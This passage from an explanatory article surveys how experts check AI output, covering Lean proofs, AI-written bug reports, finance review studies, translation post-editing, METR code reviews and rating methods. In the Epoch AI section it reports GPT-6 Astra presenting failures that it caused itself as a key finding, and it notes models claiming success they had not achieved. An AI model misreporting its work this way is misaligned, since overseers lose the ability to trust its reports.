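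Finally, somebody has to run the code. The post's author ran out of memory trying to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line formalization of a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean itself has also had a bug that affected its soundness, the guarantee that it accepts only valid proofs.

Even so, a formal proof can save a lot of reading. OpenAI published ten results in August 2026, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that the release lists twelve formal statements with their names, locations and axioms, so a person checking the translation into Lean can read those instead of 249 pages. The method is also spreading. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can follow to verify their own papers.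 In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues welcome the prospect but warn that formalizing everything as fast as possible would more likely do lasting damage than good.

A proof can be correct without anybody understanding it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that mathematicians who advise OpenAI called the October release "the beginning, not the completion". OpenAI plans to fund workshops on understanding the major results that AI produces.

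### Reports that arrive faster than experts can check them

A machine can also do part of the checking when a report describes a software flaw. If the report includes code that triggers the flaw, the software's maintainers can run it. If it contains only a plausible description, which a model can write in seconds, they have to read their own code and work out whether the attack is possible.

Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In a January 2024 blog post, *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, he complained that AI-written vulnerability reports looked convincing and so took longer to dismiss than obvious rubbish. By July 2025, in *Death by a thousand slops*, he wrote that about a fifth of that year's reports were AI slop and that only about 5% of all reports described a genuine vulnerability. Three or four people each spent between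 half an hour and three hours on every report. Even with three people spending half an hour each, the team needed about 30 hours of work per genuine vulnerability.

Later that year, a security researcher, Joshua Rogers, sent curl a long list of possible defects found with AI tools, and the project fixed about 50 bugs as a result. Poor reports kept coming, though, and at the end of January 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for reports, to remove the incentive to send bad ones. By April, Stenberg was describing less slop but a flood of reports, many of them very good, that took hours of work a day. Better reports hadn't reduced the workload, because a maintainer can close a false report but has to fix a real flaw.

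Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI suggests the same bottleneck. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so about 4% were fixed. Many of the rest may be waiting for somebody to confirm or repair them, so they aren't necessarily false reports. The bottleneck occurs outside software too. Newsroom America reports that Donald Knuth, who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, has temporarily stopped accepting error reports for his books because readers with language models can produce them faster than he can check them.

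When few reports are genuine, a checker also has to be more accurate. Suppose that 5 of 100 reports are genuine, and a maintainer recognizes all 5 but wrongly accepts one in twenty of the others. The maintainer accepts about 10 reports, and nearly half of them are false. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyze this problem for AI systems that generate candidate discoveries and keep the ones a verifier accepts. Let $g$ be the share of candidates that are genuine and new, $b$ the share that are invalid, $r$ the chance of accepting a genuine one and $\delta$ the chance of accepting an invalid one. If repeats are rare, genuine discoveries outnumber false ones among the new acceptances only while

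$$\delta < \frac{r\,g}{b}$$

As the easy discoveries run out, $g$ falls, and a checker that was accurate enough at first begins to accept more errors than discoveries. A proof checker mostly avoids this problem because its $\delta$ is close to zero.

### How much of the output a person must inspect

No tool can check most professional documents the way Lean checks proofs. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) estimated how much of a model's output a person would have to inspect on six tasks from regulated finance. The first four tasks used synthetic documents, which a script generated along with the correct answers, and the last two used real filings. Accuracy below is the average over all models and setups.

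| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Extract twelve fields from a fund's offering document | 100% |
| Screen names against a list of 36 entries, some of them near-matches | 98.3% |
| Reconcile an opening and a closing balance through 15 to 24 transactions | 79.9% |
| Classify a client under European investment rules | 88.9% |
| Summarize a filing and attribute each claim to a passage | 96.4% |
| Compare fees and withdrawal terms across four filings | 88.1% |

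The summaries and comparisons were scored only on whether the quoted passages and numbers appeared in the filings, so a summary could score well and still mislead.

Ahuja ran each task on four models: a frontier closed model, a mid-tier closed model and two with downloadable weights. Each model worked in three setups. In the plain setup, it only did the task. In the second, it also had to cite a source passage and state its confidence for each element of the answer, and decline to answer where the document gave no support. The third added a pass in which the model reread and corrected its answer. Ahuja ran every combination three times, which produced 5,093 scored elements.

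Ahuja then supposed that a reviewer inspects the elements with the lowest confidence first and stops at a cutoff. The cutoff was meant to leave errors in no more than 1% of all elements. Ahuja set it on half of the cases and applied it to the other half, as a firm would after a pilot.

| Setup | Elements correct | Share a person must inspect | Stayed within 1% | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
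| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Sources and confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| Sources, confidence and self-check | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

In the plain setup, the reviewer has to inspect every element because the model doesn't indicate which ones are more likely to be wrong. If about 4% of the elements are wrong but look as trustworthy as the rest, the reviewer can't tell which elements are safe to skip.

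The 100% figure partly reflects Ahuja's method. The plain tool got every extracted field right, so a firm that knew this from a pilot could have left those fields unchecked and stayed within the limit. Across all tasks, a reviewer who checked a random 74% of the plain output and caught every error there would leave about 1% wrong on average. Stating confidence still helps, but the fairer comparison is probably between 49% and about 74%.

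The confidence ratings were not very good at separating correct elements from incorrect ones, either. In the second setup, the chance that a correct element had a higher rating than an incorrect one was about 63%, where 50% would mean that confidence carries no information. For summaries, the average was 52%. Whether to build a workflow around sorting by confidence depends on how well the ratings work for the task.

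The self-check took 2.3 times as long as the plain setup, and Ahuja detected no improvement in accuracy. According to Ahuja's abstract, it was the only setup that failed to hold the error limit, although the second setup also exceeded it in 3 of 20 cases. The self-check's inspection share seems to be lower partly because inspection stopped too soon. Even with hindsight, the best cutoff for the self-checked output would have required inspecting 47%, more than the 44% in the table.

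Ahuja also shows why a demonstration is a poor guide to how much checking a tool will need. Of the 72 combinations of task, model and setup, 57 produced at least one fully correct run, but only 32 also met the standards for accuracy, consistency, sourcing and informative confidence over repeated runs. One model scored 31.9% on reconciliation. It did about as well as chance when asked whether the balances matched, so it could easily have answered that question correctly in a demonstration. It did much worse when asked for the size of the discrepancy.

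The study ran into the problem it was measuring. One answer key wrongly classified a client, so two models lost marks for correct answers, and a third appeared perfect because it had made the same mistake. The automated checks all passed, and Ahuja found the error only by noticing that a result looked implausible.

These percentages are shares of the elements, not of the time spent reviewing. Ahuja timed the models but no human reviewers. Skipping half the elements might save much less than half the time if checking the rest still means reading the whole filing. The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every error in the elements they check. The synthetic documents were cleaner than real ones, so the models would probably do worse in practice.

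### Questions for placing a task

A reader can use these questions to judge how expensive a model's work will be to check:

- Can a test, proof checker or source settle whether the answer is right? If so, which parts of the answer does it leave uncovered?
- Who has confirmed that the test, formal statement or answer key is itself correct?
- How long would it take to check a perfect draft, compared with doing the task unaided?
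- Does the expert already know the material, or would they have to learn it in order to check?
- Can the expert check each part separately, or does everything have to be consistent with everything else?
- Could something important be missing, and where would the expert look for it?
- What would count as having checked enough?
- Does the tool indicate which parts are likely to be wrong, and has anyone tested those indications on similar work?
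- How many drafts or reports will arrive each week, and who will have time to read them?

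## Telling repairable errors from fundamental ones

An expert who finds an error in a draft can fix it, ask the model for another draft, or discard it and do the work by hand. The number of errors is a poor guide to which option is best. Researchers have studied this problem longest in translation.

### What it costs to correct a translation

*How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier research on post-editing, in which researchers measure the time taken, the technical work (typing, deleting and moving text) and the mental effort. A common shortcut is to divide the number of edits between the draft and the corrected version by the length of the text. But a small edit can take much more judgment than a large one, which can be almost mechanical.

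Suppose a 1,000-word translation of a contract uses "renter" 40 times where the client wants "tenant". The translator can fix all 40 with one search-and-replace, but these changes add 4% to the edit rate. The translation also has the wrong word for a legal concept with no exact equivalent in the other language. Replacing that word adds only 0.1%, but the translator might need half an hour of reading to find the right one.

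Do and colleagues also report that post-editing a poor translation sometimes takes more effort than translating from scratch. This makes sense because the translator has to read the draft, work out what to keep, and then write most of the text anyway. Some types of error take more effort to correct than others, so an overall quality score doesn't predict well how much effort a draft will take to correct.

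Do and colleagues tested the effect of draft quality on a different task. They asked 30 people to write audio description, the narration that tells blind viewers what is happening on screen. None had done it before, so experts might behave differently. Each person described five videos of about two minutes. They wrote one description from scratch, corrected two poor drafts that a model had produced from only the instruction "describe the scene", and corrected two better drafts based on professional guidelines and the context of the video.

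| Starting point | Time, easier videos | Time, harder videos | Deletions per session | Text edits per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No draft | 38.4 minutes | not tested | | |
| Poor draft | 30.0 minutes | 31.9 minutes | 11.3 | 5.6 |
| Better draft | 14.0 minutes | 13.9 minutes | 1.1 | 2.4 |

The better drafts clearly helped. The poor ones may have saved some time too, but the evidence for that is weak. Do and colleagues report a *p*-value of 0.032 for the difference between a poor draft and no draft, which matches a one-sided test. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.06.

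Of the 664 descriptions that participants deleted from the poor drafts, 549 repeated something in a nearby description and 19 were untrue. Counting only factual errors would therefore have predicted almost none of this work.

One video, a neuroscience lesson, accounted for 423 of the deletions. Its narrator talks continuously, which leaves hardly any silence for descriptions, yet the poor draft contained 63, and 54 of them paused the video. A professional describer who reviewed the draft said it would probably be best to delete everything and start again. Many of the descriptions may have been accurate, but the plan behind them was wrong.

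The best choice therefore depends on what is wrong and what else it affects. An expert can work this out in four steps.

### Step 1: check what everything else depends on

An expert who corrects a draft from start to finish may polish several pages before discovering that the method was wrong. Suppose the method takes 10 minutes to check, the rest of the draft takes 50, and one draft in five has an unusable method. Checking the method first saves 50 minutes on each of those drafts, or an average of 10 minutes per draft.

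Epoch AI's tests of AI models on its own work contain a good example of a fundamental error. In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers and research design (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get, and had one attempt at each task with no human help.

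*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra had to run on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set the token budget, which limits how much text each model can produce, so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

An editor could delete that finding in a few seconds, but that wouldn't fix the report, because the low budget may also have distorted the results from the other 78% of runs. The questions that models answered within the limit were probably easier than the rest, and a model that reasons at length would look worse than one that answers briefly, so any average or ranking based on the completed runs could be wrong. The expert would have to raise the budget, repeat the experiment and analyze the new results.

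The expert could hand most of that work back to the machine, though. Once the expert has noticed the problem, writing the instruction "raise the budget and run it again" takes a few seconds. A fundamental error makes the existing draft unusable, but the expert can sometimes correct it quickly.

Noticing the problem is the difficult part, because a report like this can be fluent and consistent throughout. The expert needs to look at the settings and raw results and ask whether a surprising finding has an ordinary explanation, as the missing answers suggested here.

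A model's summary may not reveal that its work has failed. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars of computing time.

### Step 2: work out what each correction would change

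If the method is sound, the expert can work out, for each remaining error, what else in the draft would have to change if it were corrected. An error is local if correcting it requires no other changes.

Existing ways of classifying errors help with this only up to a point. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) classifies the errors of systems that answer questions about scientific papers. Two scientists asked such a system 68 questions about papers they had written, so they knew what the answers should be. They and their colleagues sorted the errors into 20 patterns in seven categories. Ten more scientists at NASA then tried the classification on their own papers. The system used Mixtral 8x7B, a small model from 2023, so the error frequencies are out of date, but the examples are still useful. The last column of this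 table is an addition to the schema.

| Type of error | Example | What the expert would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Invented document structure | Cites page 13 of a 10-page article | The page number |
| Misread equation | Uses different symbols from the paper's | The symbols |
| Wrong details | Gives differences of "less than 2%" and up to 16%, where the paper has 1% to 14% | The figures, and any conclusion drawn from them |
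| Invented terminology | Expands "BVI noise" as "Boundary Value Problem" | The whole explanation |
| Completely incorrect | Compares older and newer studies but misses the main advance in method | The whole comparison |

The invented page number and the invented terminology are both hallucinations in this schema, but they need very different repairs. BVI stands for "blade-vortex interaction", a kind of noise that helicopter rotors make. The system expanded the abbreviation wrongly and then described monopole terms, when this noise involves dipole terms, so correcting only the expansion would leave an explanation of the wrong physics.

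It also matters who classifies the errors. Asked how a team had tested a microphone array before putting it into service, the system described a test in which 8 of 185 microphones had problems. A model developer classified the error as missing detail, which suggests adding a sentence or two. The scientist who knew the project saw that the answer had left out the main test, which produced most of the lessons for improving the array, and also noted a chronological error. Someone following the developer's label might add more detail about the test already in the answer and still leave out the main one.

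The developer and the scientists differed elsewhere too. Of the 49 codes in the team's first round of labels, both used 20, the developer alone used 14, and the scientists alone used 15. The team later dropped the label "misleading" because it describes an effect that many kinds of error can have on a reader, rather than the error itself.

A list of error types can still make a review more thorough. The ten scientists first commented freely on the answers, then went through a set of questions based on the schema. All ten noticed misinterpretations of their papers unprompted, but only one noticed an invented citation detail, partly because the system had got that scientist's own name wrong. At least five noticed invented citation details when they used the questions. Since everyone used the questions on their second pass, some of the improvement may come from looking twice. Even so, it seems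 sensible to read for the argument first and then use a list to check the details.

Newer models may need a different list. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) argues that Claude Fable 5.2's weaknesses are no longer simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe. Epoch AI's November tests are consistent with this. Hong found that in research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. A reviewer can't mark any of these as a wrong word or figure. If a report emphasizes the wrong finding, the expert may have to reorganize all of it even if every sentence is true.

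### Step 3: compare the draft with work that is ready to use

Even a correct draft can need a lot of work, so the expert should estimate how long it would take to turn the draft into something they would sign or publish, including the time to add any missing parts.

The difference can be large in software, where programmers can test the main function of a change automatically but have to judge the rest themselves. METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 tested an AI agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a recent model, on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which METR also used in its timed trial of developers. Human maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours on each task. The agent, which did not see the maintainers' tests, passed them 38% of the time.

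METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's changes by hand. None was ready to merge into the project, not even the four that had passed the tests.

| Fault | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing problems | 73% | 75% |
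| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Every change had at least three of these five faults, and 20% of the changes had all five. Most of the faults are easy to fix individually. For example, one task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji. The agent's code counts the characters by adding one to a number that is never negative, then checks whether the total is zero. The total can't be zero, so a maintainer could delete the check.

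But small repairs add up. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to get each change ready to merge, and 26 minutes for those that had passed the tests. That is about a third of the time the maintainers had taken to do the whole job. These estimates are rough because METR's staff made them by comparing the agent's work with the human version, without involving the original programmers. Both projects have very high standards for documentation and testing, so the same code might need less work elsewhere.

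In March 2026, the organization published a larger study that dealt with some of these problems. Four active maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The changes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 had passed an automated test.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so a rejection doesn't always mean that a change is bad. The researchers therefore expressed the models' acceptance rates as a percentage of the human rate. Acceptance was about 24 percentage points below the automated score with this adjustment and about 35 points below without it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the test.

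The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a change:

- **The quality of the code was poor.** It was too long, for example, or ignored the project's conventions. A maintainer can usually fix this without changing how the code works.
- **It broke something else.** The change solved the original problem but damaged another part of the program. The repair might be one line, or the approach might be incompatible with the rest of the code.
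- **It didn't do its main job.** The change contained a bug or failed to solve the problem, even though it had passed the test. This is where a fundamental error is most likely, although a single wrong condition can have the same effect.

The mix of reasons for failure differed between models. Claude Opus 4 had only a slightly higher acceptance rate than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were due to code quality alone, where the earlier model would have failed the automated test. The acceptance rate alone would have shown little progress, even though the drafts had probably become easier to fix. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was noticeably weaker than the Claude models.

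However, some of the rejected changes were not nearly finished. The results were very similar when the researchers counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% ready. The researchers had also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, one of the most common faults in the 2025 review, so the maintainers were lenient in that respect.

A percentage score can also make a draft seem almost done when it isn't. Epoch AI graded its October tasks against a rubric, a list of what it would expect from an employee's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, 65%. Hong and colleagues say that a score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could hand the task over, and that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it.

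The missing 35% may be more than 35% of the work, because models may satisfy the easier items on the list first. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that somebody could run. In a design task, Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but produced a graphic with too much information. An Epoch AI designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart. To fix the crowded version, a designer would have to decide what its main point was, which is most of the work of designing a chart.

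The November tests that Hong reported had similar results. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, both still short of the standard for employees. A draft that scores 82% could be quick to fix if it lacks only a label and a source, but it may be worth very little if it lacks a valid experiment.

A score can reflect this by treating some requirements as essential. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You* describes a test by the freelance marketplace Upwork, based on 322 jobs that freelancers had already completed for paying clients. Experts wrote between 5 and 20 criteria for each job and labelled each criterion critical, important, optional or pitfall. If the agent failed any critical criterion, the job counted as incomplete, however many others it met. An expert reviewing a draft can likewise decide, before reading it, which requirements it must meet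 to be worth keeping.

### Step 4: choose the option with the least work left

This choice depends on how long it would take to fix the draft, get and check another, or do the work by hand, not on the time the expert has already spent on the draft.

METR's figures imply that the 11 changes that failed the tests would take about 48 minutes each to fix, compared with 26 minutes for those that passed and 78 minutes to do a typical task by hand. So on average, fixing even a failed change was quicker than doing the task by hand. A programmer with a failed change could also ask for a new attempt and keep whichever version was easier to fix. If the new attempt had a 38% chance of passing, and passing cut the fixing time by 22 minutes, this would save about 8 minutes on average. It would be worthwhile only if getting and judging the second version took less than that. The real saving would probably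 be smaller, because the model has already failed this task once.

Asking again makes more sense when the expert can tell the model what to change. METR points out that a comment such as "you forgot to add documentation" would easily have fixed many of the agent's faults. The agents in the two reviews of AI-written code had no chance to revise their work after comments, whereas human programmers normally do. The acceptance rates therefore measure the quality of the first drafts, not how many would have been acceptable after a round of comments. The same applies to GPT-6 Astra's experiment, where a single instruction would have corrected the premise.

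Correcting errors by hand is better when each correction requires no changes elsewhere and would take longer to explain than to make. An expert who notices a wrong page number should just change it. If they asked for a complete new draft, they would have to check everything again, including the parts that were already right.

Discarding the draft is best when the expert can't say what instruction would fix it, or when a second attempt has the same fundamental fault as the first. Repairs can also take much longer than expected, so it helps to set a time limit before starting. An expert who expects a repair to take 20 minutes could decide to stop after 40 and do the work by hand, unless the repair is clearly almost finished.

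The model may be too biased toward its own work to make this choice reliably. In the November tests, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by humans.

An expert who records these decisions for each kind of task will eventually find some tasks that rarely need repair. Epoch AI has already found one, a basic chart-making task. It dropped the task from its October tests because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. The 65% average therefore leaves out something the models do well and somewhat understates how useful they were. The same model also produced the overcrowded graphic, so a single record for all "charts" would have hidden the difference between a task worth handing over and one that still needed a designer.

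## Asking experts how useful the analysis was

A record of corrections shows how much an expert changed in a draft, but not whether the expert found it helpful or annoying, or would want another one. The usual way to find out is to ask the expert. The answers take little effort to collect, but they are easy to misread. For example, a lawyer who rates an AI-written memo 4 out of 5 might be comparing it with their own work, a trainee's memo or the last AI memo they saw.

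### Who should rate

The expert who corrected a draft is the only person who knows how much effort the corrections took, but they can't mark the draft down for errors they missed. It makes sense to ask them about the effort and a second expert about the quality, without telling the second expert whether the work began as an AI draft. Huang and colleagues had blind graders judge the quality of X-ray reports.

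Raters should also do the kind of work they are rating. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) recruited people through Prolific, an online panel, to rate their trust in a technician, in an AI assistant and in the two as a team. A clinic might want to know how outsiders see experts who use AI, but such ratings can't show whether the AI helps the experts.

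Experts can influence one another or go easy on their own department. In *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) guarded against both when they collected expert scores for reports on possible cyberattacks. The experts scored only reports from sites they weren't responsible for, and nobody could see anyone else's scores until everyone had finished.

### Give raters a baseline

In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) included the comparison in their rating scale. Their system drafts reports for patients with conditions such as diabetes from medication records, device readings and a short dialogue. Each draft covers what happened, why it matters and what to do next, with charts beside the text.

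Three physicians checked and edited 24 drafts between them. After each draft, they answered 12 questions on a scale from 1 to 10, where 5 meant as good as the reports they write by hand. Writing a report by hand typically takes at least 15 minutes.

| Question | Average score (5 = own work) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy about whether the patient followed the treatment | 5.25 |
| Assessment of urgency | 5.04 |
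| Overall satisfaction | 4.87 |
| Time and effort saved | 4.79 |
| Recommended interventions | 4.42 |
| All 12 questions | 4.86 |

The analysis scored an average of 4.86 out of 10, which on this scale means it was nearly as good as the physicians' own work. The physicians changed about 8.3% of the text, a rough figure because they recorded their edits in bands such as 10–30%. They raised one minor safety concern and no critical ones. The recommended interventions, arguably the part that matters most to a patient, scored lowest, and the overall average does not show this.

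The drafts did not clearly save time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reviewing a draft took about as long as writing a report, but they base this on the physicians' ratings and report no measured times. The average rating of 4.79 is not significantly different from 5. If the 24 scores are independent, the true average probably lies between about 4.4 and 5.1, so the physicians are unlikely to have felt that the drafts saved them much time.

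Zhang and colleagues call their explanation the "accountability paradox". A physician who signs a report is liable for all of it, and malpractice insurance often excludes incidents involving AI, so the physician has to verify every statement, no matter how accurate the drafts usually are. If this is right, replacing their small model, Qwen3-8B, with a much better one would have saved little time. The explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it. Studying the patient's charts might instead take up most of the 15 minutes, regardless of who writes the report.

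The physicians' averages also differed, at 5.31, 4.28 and 5.00. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how well each physician tolerates AI-written text. But the statistics imply that each physician scored a different set of eight reports, so the second physician might have received worse drafts. Giving all three a few of the same reports would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

The study reports high reliability, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.89. This statistic measures whether answers to the 12 questions rise and fall together, not whether the physicians agree with one another. A high value can be a warning sign, because it also results when raters answer all 12 questions from one general impression.

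### Ask one thing at a time

A short questionnaire could keep four matters apart:

| Matter | Possible question |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How much of the draft was wrong or missing? |
| Usefulness | Compared with having no draft, did it make this case easier or harder to do well? |
| Effort saved | Compared with doing the work yourself, how tiring was it to check and correct the draft? |
| Willingness to use again | Would you want a draft for your next case of this kind? |

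Experts can easily rate an analysis's usefulness differently from its quality. A lawyer who negotiated a contract has no use for even a flawless summary of it, while a poor literature review can be worth having if it turns up one important paper.

Okada and colleagues found such a divergence in their work on security operations centres, where analysts investigate alerts about possible attacks and write reports on them. Their system, MESSALA, uses a language model to comment on reports that analysts have already written, rather than to draft them. Three veteran practitioners rated the comments that MESSALA and a simpler prompt produced on 18 reports. A language model answered the same rating questions about a larger set of reports.

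| Question (scored 1 to 5) | Simpler prompt, human raters | MESSALA, human raters | Simpler prompt, model as rater | MESSALA, model as rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 3.00 | 4.00 | 4.03 | 4.35 |
| Accuracy | 4.00 | 3.67 | 4.15 | 4.41 |
| Specific, concrete advice | 2.67 | 4.67 | 4.03 | 4.51 |
| Help for novices | 4.00 | 4.67 | 3.48 | 3.65 |
| Help for veterans | 3.00 | 3.67 | 4.08 | 4.35 |

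The practitioners rated MESSALA higher on everything except accuracy. Averaging the five questions would hide that exception, giving MESSALA 4.1 against 3.3. Replacing the practitioners with the model rater would also have hidden it, because the model rated MESSALA as more accurate.

One practitioner explained that MESSALA sometimes made too much of minor issues, which sounds like a complaint about its priorities rather than its correctness. The two are hard to distinguish in the questionnaire, because the accuracy question covered both whether the comments correctly identified errors and how well they matched an expert's feedback.

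The evidence is also thin. The three raters worked for the same company as the researchers and had already given interviews that shaped the system's criteria. All ten of their average scores are multiples of a third, which suggests that each rater gave one overall score per question. If so, the gap in accuracy is one point in total across the three raters.

Okada and colleagues also ran a test that didn't depend on ratings. They put defects into 44 reports, for example by removing the reasoning behind a conclusion, and judged whether the comments pointed them out. MESSALA's comments at least partly covered 38 of the defects, compared with 31 for the simpler prompt. This is better evidence that MESSALA finds real problems. But the test didn't penalize comments about trivial problems, which was the practitioner's complaint.

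Surveys may need several scales for trust alone. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and found that they came to see AI as more reliable, while their trust increasingly differed across reliability, data safety and ethics. A single question about trust would not have distinguished the three.

The question format also matters. Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues compared direct scoring of AI-written text with A/B testing, agreement with a stated criterion, and picking the best and worst of a set. Choosing between two drafts avoids the problem of one rater giving a 4 where another would give a 3, but it doesn't show whether either draft is worth having.

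### Ask more than once

*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that most studies of AI-assisted decisions last a single session, so they can't show whether an effect persists. Kuang, Jahangirzadeh Soure and colleagues (2026) ran five sessions over three weeks for *It Became My Buddy, But I’m Not Afraid to Disagree*. The 12 participants were usability evaluators, who watch recordings of people trying out a product and note where the users have trouble. Eight were professionals and four were graduate students with internship experience.

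Each participant analyzed 15 videos, a third of them without help and the rest with one of two assistants. Both assistants used versions of GPT-4, now several generations old. The researchers had prompted one to act as an experienced evaluator and the other as a novice, then compared their suggestions with a list of problems the researchers had compiled by hand. The experienced assistant found 76% of the problems, and 93% of its suggestions were correct. The novice assistant found 54%, and 80% of its suggestions were correct. Participants knew the two only as versions A and B.

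After each video, participants rated efficiency, trust and several other qualities from 1 to 5. Average ratings for efficiency and trust started high, fell in the second session, and recovered from the third onward. One participant was very impressed at first, became more critical after noticing mistakes, and then learned what to expect. Participants also ignored more suggestions in the second session (16%) than in the first (8%). Some participants differed from the average pattern, starting out sceptical and trusting the assistants more with each correct suggestion.

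Participants gave the two assistants almost the same score for expertise in the first session and began to tell them apart only in the second. A company that ran a one-session trial could have concluded that the better assistant wasn't worth paying for. By the end, median satisfaction was 9 out of 10 for the experienced assistant and 7.5 for the novice.

Asking people before they have used a tool is even less informative. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), participants expected to do better when they thought AI would help them, but their ratings after the task were no higher.

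For a tool in daily use, it makes sense to question experts right after individual cases, while they still remember the details, and to repeat the questions after several weeks. The same people need to answer each time, because if those who dislike the tool stop using it and drop out of the survey, the average rating will rise even though nobody has changed their mind.

### Turn comments into evidence

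A comment can explain why an expert gave the analysis a low score. Experts tend to give more useful comments when asked about particular events than when asked for opinions. For example, "What was the last thing you had to change, and why?" is harder to answer vaguely than "What did you think of the draft?"

To analyze many comments, researchers code them by giving each comment one or more short labels, such as "too long" or "wrong source", and grouping the labels into themes. Kuang and colleagues used inductive coding, deriving the labels from the interviews themselves. Okada and colleagues used template analysis on 337 comments from their interviews with 15 security practitioners. They began with labels based on published guidelines and added new ones when a comment didn't fit. Starting from a template makes studies easier to compare, but coders may try to fit an unexpected complaint into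 an existing label.

Researchers often stop interviewing once further interviews produce no new labels, a point they call saturation. Okada and colleagues found no new labels after the fourteenth interview. Since they held only 15, their claim of saturation rests on one interview.

Coding involves judgment, so two people should label the same comments separately and compare results. In *Not Just Novelty* (2024), a study of 12 people who used an AI writing tool in ten sessions, one author coded the interviews and two others verified the codes. Verification can catch clear mistakes, but the verifiers saw the first coder's codes before forming their own view, like an expert who starts from a draft.

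The percentage of matching labels exaggerates agreement, because coders sometimes match by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matches and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two coders each apply the label "wrong source" to 20% of comments. By chance, they would both apply it to 4% and both withhold it from 64%, so $p_e$ is 68%. If they match on 80%, kappa is 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38, so their agreement is much less impressive than it first appears.

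High agreement doesn't prove that the answers are right. Kuang and colleagues used a version of kappa for larger groups to measure whether evaluators found the same usability problems. Kappa rose from 0.40 without an assistant to 0.62 with the experienced assistant. Kuang and colleagues present this as a gain in reliability, but the evaluators had all seen the same suggestions, so their agreement would also have risen if they had all accepted the same mistakes.

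When reporting themes, it is better to count people than comments, since one irritated expert can mention the same fault ten times.

### Thirteen scientists and an ocean current

*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey with detailed logs on a task whose results can't be checked quickly. Thirteen climate scientists assessed the stability of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of currents that carries heat and nutrients through the Atlantic. Researchers disagree about how close the circulation is to collapse. Scientists writing an assessment have to weigh conflicting evidence and agree on how confident to be, and they can't run an experiment to check whether they got it right.

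The work took place over five weeks in late 2025. Google's Gemini drafted an outline, which the scientists revised. Gemini expanded the revised outline into a draft report, and groups of scientists reworked each section. Gemini then merged the sections, and four of the scientists made a final pass.

| Stage | Words in Gemini's draft | Words after revision | Versions | Logged time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
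| Outline | 798 | 2,107 | 16 | 5 h 17 min |
| Separate sections | 3,475 | 8,269 | 78 | 33 h 48 min |
| Full report | 7,787 | 7,918 | 10 | 7 h 28 min |
| Total | | | 104 | 46 h 33 min |

Buck and colleagues report that 93.9% of the draft report survived, meaning that 123 of its 131 sentences had a counterpart in the final version. They also report that the scientists contributed 58.3% of the final content, because the report grew to 288 sentences and 168 of them had no counterpart in the draft.

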